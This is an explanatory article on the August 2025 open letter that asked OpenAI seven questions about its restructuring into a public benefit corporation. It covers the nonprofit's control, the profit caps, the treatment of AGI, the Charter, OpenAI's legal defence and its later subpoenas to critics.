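# The August 2025 open letter asking OpenAI to disclose the terms of its restructuring

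## OpenAI's structure and the dispute before the letter

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015 and later set up a business that the charity controlled. On 4 August 2025, a group of watchdogs, former employees and California nonprofits published an open letter with seven questions about OpenAI's plan to change that arrangement by turning the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. OpenAI calls the change a recapitalization, while its critics call it a restructuring. Most of the letter's questions are about whether existing protections will survive the change.

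### A charity whose beneficiary is everyone

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) in Delaware in December 2015. They feared that Google would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. They thought a company answerable to shareholders was the wrong owner for AGI. The original certificate of incorporation, reproduced in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dedicated the nonprofit's property "irrevocably" to its purposes and barred private persons from benefiting from its income or assets. Donors gave about $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024).

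In 2020 OpenAI rewrote the statement of purpose in that certificate. The original purpose included funding AI research and seeking to open source the results "when applicable". The new one is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself. OpenAI had already made a "stop-and-assist" commitment in its Charter, a published statement of the principles by which it pursues the mission. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

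Directors of any corporation owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, shareholders can sue directors who breach this duty. A charity's directors must serve its charitable purpose, but it has no shareholders, and the members of the public who lose out when directors neglect that purpose generally have no right to sue. State law therefore makes the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, responsible for enforcing it. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California were thus the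 main people outside OpenAI with the power to enforce its mission.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

By 2019 OpenAI thought that building AGI would take around $10 billion, far more than it could raise from donors. It therefore created what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but was under the nonprofit's management. The nonprofit wholly owned a manager company, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to govern the business. This gave the nonprofit more control than a majority shareholder normally has, because its board could give orders directly instead of working through a second board.

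Under the company's operating agreement, its duty to the mission and the Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Investors and employees signed paperwork accepting that the Charter came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

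The profit cap limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated caps with each investor individually and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

Critics have disagreed about how much the cap was worth. The California petitioners called it "preposterously high" and calculated that the nonprofit would receive no more than 2 percent of profits for the foreseeable future. The economist Luigi Zingales argued that such a high cap hardly constrains fundraising, so OpenAI had little need to escape it. Both points are fair for a company of ordinary success. But the cap was designed for the extreme case, in which AGI produces, in OpenAI's phrase, "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe its investors and staff, leaving the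 nonprofit to own nearly everything.

The last protection limited OpenAI's licences to Microsoft, its largest early investor, to technology short of AGI, and gave the nonprofit's board the power to decide when AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". He also listed nonprofit control, the directors' duty to the mission, board independence and the profit caps, and credited the structure with keeping OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. OpenAI's critics have quoted that testimony against it ever since.

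In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The California petitioners blame pressure from Microsoft and from employees with equity, and conclude that the board could not exercise the control it formally had. This explanation comes from advocates, but the outcome is not in dispute. That outcome also complicates the critics' case, because the structure they wanted to preserve had already failed one serious test.

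### What a PBC changes

A PBC is legally a company, not a charity. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The law does not rank these. A director satisfies the duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

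Under the same statute, directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the shares. At the $300 billion valuation OpenAI had reached by the spring of 2025, that stake would be worth $6 billion. For a company listed on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its own governing documents require publication.

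These are defaults, and Delaware lets a company add duties and powers in its certificate of incorporation, so a PBC could in principle bind its directors to put the mission first. An outsider can therefore learn much more about a company's duties from its certificate than from the label "public benefit corporation".

### From the December plan to the May reversal

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned to convert. OpenAI set out its plan on 27 December. The PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for PBC shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. OpenAI expected the shares to make it one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history.

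OpenAI said it needed to restructure to raise capital, because rivals were spending hundreds of billions of dollars and investors at that scale wanted conventional equity. It also complained that the existing structure did not let its board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission. Fortune (2024) reported that the limits on investors' returns and the special treatment of AGI were likely to change as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, saw "red flags" and found it unexplained, among other things, how OpenAI would distribute voting rights.

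On 9 April 2025 a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned Bonta to go to court. The petition was a formal step that would oblige his office to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). Their core argument was that OpenAI moved its staff, work product and computing resources out of the charity and into a business in 2019, and that this was lawful for a charity only because it kept control of the business. If the charity lost that control, they argued, charitable assets would have passed to private investors.

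The coalition took its remedy from the 1990s, when California regulators made nonprofit health providers that were becoming companies fund independent foundations at full value. It wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring, account for everything the nonprofit owned, and move those assets to nonprofits with genuinely independent boards. On 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

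A second group thought that no payment could be enough. Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, wrote to both attorneys general on 17 April with Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. More than 30 people signed the letter, including former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Not for Private Gain (2025), as the letter is titled, argues that given the nonprofit's stated purpose of making AGI go well for humanity, control over a leading AGI developer is its most useful asset, and no sum of money could buy comparable influence elsewhere. It gives the analogy of a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

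The signatories also answered the argument about capital, pointing out that OpenAI's board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission. The board could not favor investors at the mission's expense, and the signatories suspected that OpenAI wanted the freedom to do so. They also noted that the promised wealth was not new, since the nonprofit would be exchanging an economic interest it already held for shares, and that OpenAI had put no price on the control the nonprofit would give up.

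The claim that no price could be enough is probably too strong. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, which first reported on the letter, suggests that a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion, lobbying for binding safeguards on every AI developer, might do more for the mission than control of one company that others could overtake. OpenAI had not proposed anything like this. It had a strong reason to hurry, because investors could reportedly reclaim most of the $46 billion it had raised since October if it missed certain deadlines, the earliest at the end of 2025.

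On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The business would still become a PBC, with the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder in it. OpenAI would also remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

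### Why the reversal did not settle the matter

Hedley, Whitmer and three colleagues replied on 12 May in Not For Private Gain (2025). They granted that the new plan might be a step in the right direction but asked what "control" would mean. A controlling shareholder can usually elect directors and sometimes remove them, but it does not run the company. In 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, Whitmer described the old nonprofit as having its "hand on the lever". Under the new plan, the nonprofit would only help choose who ran the company.

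Even if the nonprofit could fire the PBC's directors for putting profit ahead of safety, their replacements would face the same facts and the same duty to balance, and might feel bound to make the same choice. The attorneys general would also be weaker, because they have authority only over the nonprofit's board and can't make it do anything beyond its own powers.

The power to choose replacement directors would still be worth having, because Delaware's standard is so forgiving that directors who wanted to strongly favor the mission could usually do so lawfully. But the law would not require them to favor it. The nonprofit could sue as a large shareholder, though only to enforce the duty to balance the mission against other interests, since the mission would have no priority by default.

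The group compared both plans with the existing structure, assuming Delaware's default rules wherever OpenAI had promised nothing more:

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit ranks below the mission | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe the mission a duty that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Profit caps, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Yes | Rumored no | No |
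| Commitment to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

As a remedy, they proposed writing the mission's priority into the PBC's certificate of incorporation and either giving the nonprofit at least the powers it held under the operating agreement or creating an equally independent enforcer.

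The dispute reached a wider public on 18 June, when two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025). The online report collects documented concerns about OpenAI under four headings: the restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. The first finding under restructuring is the removal of the 100-fold profit cap. The publishers were not neutral, since the Tech Oversight Project had signed the April letter and the Midas Project would help organize the August one. The report was useful because it gathered hundreds of sources in one place.

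At the start of August, OpenAI had not published the PBC's certificate of incorporation or said whether the PBC's directors would owe their first duty to the mission. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how large the nonprofit's stake would be, what the nonprofit would receive for giving up profits above the caps, or whether it could fire the PBC's directors. OpenAI had not committed the PBC to the stop-and-assist promise or explained who would own AGI. Only excerpts of the operating agreement were public, so outsiders could not fully list the powers the nonprofit stood to lose.

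## What the letter asked, and why

The open letter went online at 6 a.m. Eastern time on 4 August 2025, in a week when many people expected OpenAI to release GPT-5. Two of its three organizers had opposed the restructuring since April. One was the group that led the drafting of Not for Private Gain, and the other was the California coalition that had petitioned Bonta. The coalition had grown to more than 60 organizations and now called itself EyesOnOpenAI. The third organizer was the Midas Project, a watchdog that began in early 2024 and relies mostly on volunteers for its campaigns.

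More than 100 people and groups signed at first, according to the organizers' press release (Encode, 2025). They included over 50 professors and nine former OpenAI "team members", a looser term than "employees". One of the nine, Helen Toner, had sat on the nonprofit's board and voted to fire Altman in 2023. The others included the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Scott Aaronson, according to *OpenAI Sparks Trust Crisis*, a repost of news about the letter. Hinton and Hart signed again, and two more Nobel laureates, the physicists Giorgio Parisi and Sheldon Glashow, joined them. The Midas Project later counted more than 10,000 signatures, most of which must have come from the general public.

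The signatories wrote to OpenAI as the "legal beneficiaries of your charitable mission", a phrase quoted in Al-Sibai's *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*. They reasoned that everyone is a beneficiary of a charity meant to benefit all humanity. They objected that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table", since the same leadership was negotiating for both the charity and the business that stood to gain. Meanwhile, the beneficiaries could not "see the contract, know the terms, or sign off on the decision".

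This status gave the signatories a good moral claim to an answer, but they could not force OpenAI to give one. Only the attorneys general could enforce the nonprofit's purpose, and the April letters had asked them to step in. By August it was harder to argue that they should block the plan outright, because OpenAI now said the nonprofit would stay in control. The dispute was now about the terms, which OpenAI had not published. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said in the press release that the organizers were "trying to take OpenAI's leadership at their word" and wanted to see "the receipts".

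Asking for disclosure probably also helped hold the alliance together. The California coalition had wanted the nonprofit's assets moved to independent charities, while Not for Private Gain held that no payment could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. Both needed the same documents to argue their cases.

In substance, the seven questions were:

1. Will OpenAI still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission ahead of profit?
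2. Will the nonprofit keep control of the business?
3. Which of the nonprofit's directors will receive equity in the new company?
4. Will OpenAI keep the profit caps, and its promise to devote profits above them to humanity?
5. Will OpenAI commercialize AGI, or will the nonprofit control it?
6. Will OpenAI stand by its Charter, including the stop-and-assist commitment?
7. Will OpenAI publish the operating agreement and estimates of the profits above the caps?

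Some reposts, *OpenAI Sparks Trust Crisis* among them, mention eight questions, but the organizers' own release lists seven.

### Duty, control and conflicts of interest

The question about legal duty came from a change in OpenAI's wording. *The OpenAI Files* compares two of the company's statements. In 2019 OpenAI said it had designed the company to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it said that a PBC must "balance" the interests of shareholders, other stakeholders and the public. In May 2025 OpenAI described a PBC as a company that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission", which is a much weaker duty than putting the mission first.

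The later statements describe only Delaware's default, though, and the signatories wanted to know whether OpenAI would write a stricter duty into its certificate of incorporation. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also presented the loss of a primary duty to the mission as the central objection to the May plan. Not everyone who objected disliked PBCs. Michael Dorff, a professor at UCLA School of Law, wrote a book on how to become one. In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, he and Tyler Whitmer, a lead author of *Not for Private Gain*, concluded that OpenAI "must commit to more than what it has disclosed so far".

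OpenAI had partly answered the question about control in May, when it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. But "control" could mean very different powers. 80,000 Hours gives the example of releasing an AI model that would make money but harm the public. Under the old structure, the nonprofit could block the release itself. If it could only choose the PBC's directors, it would have to rely on them to block it.

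OpenAI had given regulators slightly more detail than it had given the public. Its May letter to Bonta indicated that the nonprofit would be able to fire the PBC's directors, according to a summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an investigative post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The summary also warns that the nonprofit would lose direct ownership and day-to-day control. Without the legal text, outsiders could not tell when the nonprofit could fire the directors or what lesser powers it would have.

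The signatories asked about directors' equity because the board had to approve the deal on the nonprofit's behalf. A director who expected shares in the new company would have had a personal reason to accept terms that favored the company over the nonprofit. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the old limits on directors' financial interests would carry over.

Directors can also have conflicts of interest through their other businesses and roles. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* cites *The OpenAI Files*, which documents potential conflicts for the board's chair, Bret Taylor, and two other directors, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo. Each runs a business that buys from OpenAI or could gain from its commercial success. Another director, Fidji Simo, served on the board while it pursued the restructuring and then became OpenAI's CEO of Applications. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group,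 raised a similar concern about Altman, who sat on the nonprofit's board, ran the business and invested in outside companies that might work with OpenAI. None of this proves that a director acted improperly, but most of these conflicts would have remained even if OpenAI had truthfully answered that no director would receive equity.

### The profit caps

Altman had told staff in May that OpenAI would remove the caps on investors' profits. The signatories still had reason to ask about the caps, because OpenAI had not said what the nonprofit would get in return. Existing investors had also accepted the caps when they invested. If OpenAI lifted the caps for them too, they would receive profits they had agreed to leave to the nonprofit.

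Later investors accepted much lower caps than the 100 times set for the first round. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, by 2021 Altman was saying the multiple was in "single digits now", apparently referring to new investments.

In November 2023, The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* mentioned in passing that a rule change would raise those limits by 20 percent a year from 2025. The Information had also reported the change, but OpenAI had not acknowledged it. On the letter's website, the organizers cited it as an example of OpenAI quietly altering a core promise.

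A cap that grows 20 percent a year becomes a thousand times larger in about 38 years, since 1.2^38 is roughly 1,000. A cap of $100 billion would then have reached $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. A limit that high would leave little for the nonprofit in almost any future.

When the letter appeared, the evidence for the 20 percent rule was press reporting. It became much stronger in May 2026, when the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was shown a Microsoft memo from January 2023. The memo set a target return of $92 billion on Microsoft's $13 billion investment, rising by 20 percent a year from 2025. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) and The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* report the $92 billion figure, and The Next Web also reports the annual increase. The target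 is about seven times the investment, which fits Altman's "single digits".

The $92 billion, which The Next Web calls a projection, also worked as a cap. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, explained that every investor had such a target and that the nonprofit would receive whatever remained after OpenAI had paid them all. The targets totaled $275 billion, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. The nonprofit's own share of this was $6.08 billion, or 2.2 percent, close to the 2 percent that the California petitioners had calculated. Nearly all of the nonprofit's potential wealth therefore lay above the caps, and each annual increase in the caps reduced it.

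The table applies the 20 percent rule to the $100 billion example and the $275 billion total. It leaves out a further adjustment for inflation and assumes that OpenAI pays investors nothing in the meantime.

| Years of growth | Cap that starts at $100 billion | All targets, starting at $275 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | $207 billion | $570 billion |
| 10 | $619 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| 20 | $3.8 trillion | $10.5 trillion |
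| 38 | $102 trillion | $281 trillion |

The rule might have been better for the nonprofit in practice than the 38-year figure suggests. The outcome depended on whether OpenAI's value grew faster than the caps, and for a while it grew far faster. Investors valued the company at $300 billion in the spring of 2025 and at $852 billion in May 2026. If the 2023 terms had still applied in 2026 and OpenAI had paid out that whole $852 billion, two increases of 20 percent would have raised the $275 billion to $396 billion, leaving about $456 billion for the nonprofit. The true figure would have been lower, because OpenAI also owed returns to investors who joined after 2023. The $852 billion is also a valuation of a company that no longer had caps. Even so, the calculation suggests that a growing cap could have left the nonprofit a great deal if AGI made OpenAI very valuable very quickly, though it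 would have left far less if the profits had taken decades to arrive.

### AGI and the Charter

The Economist explained that under the old arrangement, investors were not supposed to earn a return from AGI, and Microsoft's licence excluded it. In the summer of 2025, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were renegotiating their deal, including its terms on AGI, gave the signatories a specific reason to ask what would happen to this safeguard. Encode wrote in the press release that handing control of AGI to for-profit actors would be "a betrayal of OpenAI's charitable mission".

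OpenAI may have given up part of this safeguard in 2023. Luciano-Adams reports that at the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that year's agreement had expanded Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI. Molo was describing the contract during cross-examination, so his account may be inaccurate, and having access to a technology is different from governing it. But his claim is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement to the Senate in May 2023 that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern. If Molo was right, the signatories were asking OpenAI to preserve a protection that was already weaker than they thought. That would strengthen their case for publishing the contracts, because outsiders could not have known about the change.

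The question about the Charter partly concerned its legal status. The operating agreement had made the Charter binding on the old company. If a new company replaced the old one without adopting a similar clause, the Charter could stay on OpenAI's website without binding the new company.

The stop-and-assist commitment also seemed more likely to matter than it had in 2018. If many companies were going to build AGI, as Altman now expected, a competitor was more likely to get close to it before OpenAI did. OpenAI could still avoid stopping to assist fairly easily, because someone has to decide whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough about safety, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in deciding that the rival doesn't qualify. Recommitting would therefore have constrained OpenAI fairly little. A more demanding question would have been who judges whether the conditions have been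 met.

### The operating agreement and the money at stake

The last question was a request for documents that would have helped answer most of the others. The operating agreement already existed, so OpenAI could have published it immediately, perhaps after removing confidential details about individual investors. Outsiders could then have compared the full old and new terms instead of working from excerpts.

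Outsiders could estimate the profit caps fairly well, but nobody can say with any confidence how much profit would exceed them. Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps reached only about $272 billion, very close to the $275 billion that later came out in court. The same post cites the economist Anton Korinek's estimate that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide, a 57-fold range.

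Even the lowest figure shows why the signatories cared. If OpenAI captured just a thousandth of $1.25 quadrillion, it would have $1.25 trillion, more than four times the $275 billion owed under the 2023 terms. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had said that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". If it never built AGI, there might be nothing above the caps. Any estimate would depend heavily on assumptions like these, but the advisers valuing the nonprofit's interest had to make some. Publishing those assumptions would have let others check whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price.

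### OpenAI's record on safety commitments

On the letter's website, the organizers also argued that OpenAI's past conduct gave the public good reason not to rely on its assurances. They alleged that OpenAI had silenced departing staff, withheld computing power it had promised for safety work, rushed safety assessments, and published safety documents late or not at all. The evidence for these allegations varies in strength.

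The allegation about departing staff is the best supported. A Vox journalist who saw the exit agreement in May 2024 reported that it barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. For years, the agreements kept the people who knew most about OpenAI's safety work from speaking freely about it. OpenAI released former employees from these terms after the report, which helps explain how several of them could sign the August letter.

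The claim about computing power concerns the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. NBC DFW reports that OpenAI announced the team in 2023 and disbanded it in 2024. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, wrote on leaving in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His role gives his account weight, but neither his account nor the team's disbanding shows how much computing power the team received or how far that fell short of the promise.

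Late safety documents are easier to check, because both models and safety reports have publication dates. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and said it didn't need one because the model was not at the frontier. Some evidence that OpenAI cut corners on safety reviews came only later. According to The Next Web, former director Tasha McCauley told the jury in 2026 that Altman had falsely claimed that the legal department had approved launching GPT-4 Turbo in India without a review by the safety board. McCauley was not a neutral witness, since she had voted to fire Altman, but she testified under oath.

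This record made it reasonable to ask OpenAI for binding terms instead of assurances, though it could not show that the new terms were bad. The seven questions were not proof that OpenAI had broken a legal duty. OpenAI may have been silent on some of them because it did not yet have an answer, since in August it was still negotiating with Microsoft and talking to the attorneys general. That would not explain its silence about the operating agreement, which had been in force for years. And if OpenAI waited until every term was final before publishing any, the public would learn what it had lost only when it was too late to object.

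## How OpenAI responded

OpenAI had made its fullest case for the new plan almost three months before the August letter. On 15 May 2025 its lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page answer to the California coalition's petition.

### The defence of May 2025

The lawyers mainly argued that the nonprofit would stay in charge. OpenAI told Bonta that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for significant decisions, including any sale of the company or change to its mission. These powers would let the nonprofit get its way on most things, provided it was willing to threaten to dismiss the directors.

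Not for Private Gain answered that any replacement directors would have the same duty to balance competing interests. OpenAI's lawyers did not dispute this. They described the duty and counted it as an advantage because it would make the company accountable to investors. They did not mention any right for the nonprofit to block the release of a particular model, though their list of the nonprofit's powers may not have been complete.

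The lawyers said the nonprofit had "emerged stronger than ever" from Altman's firing and return in 2023, with five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The petitioners saw the same events as proof that the board could not use its powers. The new policies don't resolve that concern. By OpenAI's own account, Altman came back after virtually all of its employees supported him, and a future board could face the same pressure.

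OpenAI argued that its old structure put its mission at risk by limiting how much money it could raise. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion, while Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. If OpenAI fell behind, its lawyers warned, AGI might belong to a few companies with no charitable mission.

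OpenAI did need money, but the lawyers' complaint was about the kind of shares it could offer. OpenAI could have issued ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation whose certificate of incorporation put the mission first, as Not for Private Gain had proposed three days earlier. The lawyers did not explain why investors would refuse those shares.

Their argument also assumed that OpenAI had to build AGI itself. They described the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity", whereas the nonprofit's certificate says only that it must ensure AGI does so. Their best support was a line in the Charter saying that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. But the Charter also contains the stop-and-assist commitment, so OpenAI had once accepted that it should give up the lead in some circumstances.

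The lawyers said the nonprofit would also gain resources. It would exchange its existing interest for a substantial stake in the PBC and have access to the company's technology and staff, which they said could make it the best-resourced charity in history. The critics had responded to an earlier version of this argument by saying the nonprofit would only be swapping one form of wealth for another. The lawyers gave no figure for the stake, so nobody could check whether the swap was fair.

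However, they helped the critics' case when they argued that OpenAI had never diverted charitable assets. They wrote that those assets were mainly the nonprofit's "capped and residual equity stakes" in the business. The residual stake was the right to everything above the profit caps. If it was one of the charity's main assets, the price OpenAI put on it was central to whether the restructuring was lawful, and the public had good reason to ask what that price was.

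Some of the lawyers' narrower points were stronger. They noted that when California made nonprofit health providers fund independent foundations in the 1990s, it relied on a statute about health facilities, and OpenAI is not one. They also pointed out that charities can control businesses, as the Mozilla Foundation controls the maker of the Firefox browser. But the foundation owns all of that company, so the company has no outside shareholders whose interests compete with the mission.

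The lawyers also said it was "just not true" that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control. That was unfair to the petitioners, who had written before OpenAI dropped that plan.

OpenAI's lawyers ended their defence by questioning the critics' motives. They wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors had "sponsored a false narrative" for commercial gain, and that the petitioners' legal positions echoed those of competitors "who stand to gain from its downfall". Musk did have an obvious commercial interest, and Bonta's office had refused in April to let him sue on the state's behalf, but an argument isn't wrong because a competitor also makes it. In March the judge in Musk's lawsuit had called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. That was not enough for her to halt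 the restructuring, but it suggests that the critics' legal case was serious.

### After the August letter

OpenAI does not appear to have published a point-by-point answer to the seven questions. Al-Sibai's article on the letter includes no comment from the company. In April, by contrast, an OpenAI spokesperson gave Fortune a statement about the critics' letter to the attorneys general.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said that its staff met privately with OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoenas and asked for details of the restructuring, but that the representatives did not answer their questions.

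In September, Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, announced that the nonprofit's stake in the PBC would be worth more than $100 billion, about a fifth of the $500 billion at which investors then valued the company. The signatories had asked for an estimate of the profits above the caps that the nonprofit would give up in return, but Taylor did not provide one.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's lawyers had sent subpoenas demanding documents to several of the letter's organizers as part of the company's lawsuit with Musk.

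### The subpoenas

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, accusing it of putting business interests ahead of its founding agreement. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets. OpenAI called the bid a sham and filed counterclaims in April, accusing Musk of a campaign of harassment. In August 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk must face those claims (Malay Mail, 2025). OpenAI therefore had a legitimate reason to look for evidence of who had helped him.

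OpenAI also had some reason to ask about Meta. According to a court filing released on 21 August, Musk had asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to help finance the bid (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates the delivery to early August. The demands cite the open letter by title and web address, so OpenAI's lawyers probably finished them after the letter came out on 4 August.

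On 19 August, a process server knocked on Tyler Johnston's door in Oklahoma while Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, was away in California. He later received two 15-page subpoenas by email, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

By October, at least seven nonprofits had said they received subpoenas from OpenAI. The others were the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the campaign group Ekō, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI. The seven included at least one member of each of the three groups behind the August letter.

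Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the list of documents it wanted from Encode. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduces all nine requests:

| Documents OpenAI wanted from Encode | Only about Musk or other named parties? |
| --- | --- |
| Musk's involvement in founding Encode | Yes |
| Coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute on Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
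| Messages exchanged with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| Donations, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| Every funder, with amounts and dates | No |
| OpenAI's governance and structure, and any change to them | No |
| SB 53, a California AI bill, and its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| Musk's involvement in the August open letter | Yes |
| The February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | No |

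The Midas Project's list was similar but left out the bill. Johnston said complying would in practice have meant naming every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Some of the sources for *The OpenAI Files* had spoken in confidence. OpenAI also wanted the San Francisco Foundation's information on OpenAI's structure and governance, and Legal Advocates' records on two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

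The court also had doubts about how much OpenAI was asking for. A magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's bid, but reconsidered in August after "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that by the end of the month the judge had blocked further demands about the bid and Meta's role for the time being. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that their requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years" of documents. The ruling concerned evidence about the bid, so it did not show that the subpoenas to nonprofits were improper. Still, the judge thought OpenAI was pushing a limited permission too far, which is close to the nonprofits' own complaint.

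The recipients were harmed even without handing everything over. Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so a single serious lawsuit could probably shut it down. Encode, which had three staff, found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

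### Kwon's explanation and the charge of retaliation

Calvin made his story public in October, after California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI companies to be more transparent and protects whistleblowers. He accused OpenAI of using its fight with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics, and said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff.

Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Fortune (2025) reports that he called subpoenas a standard way to gather information in any lawsuit. He gave a similar reason for subpoenaing the Midas Project, describing it as one of several groups, some "suddenly newly formed", whose campaigns backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

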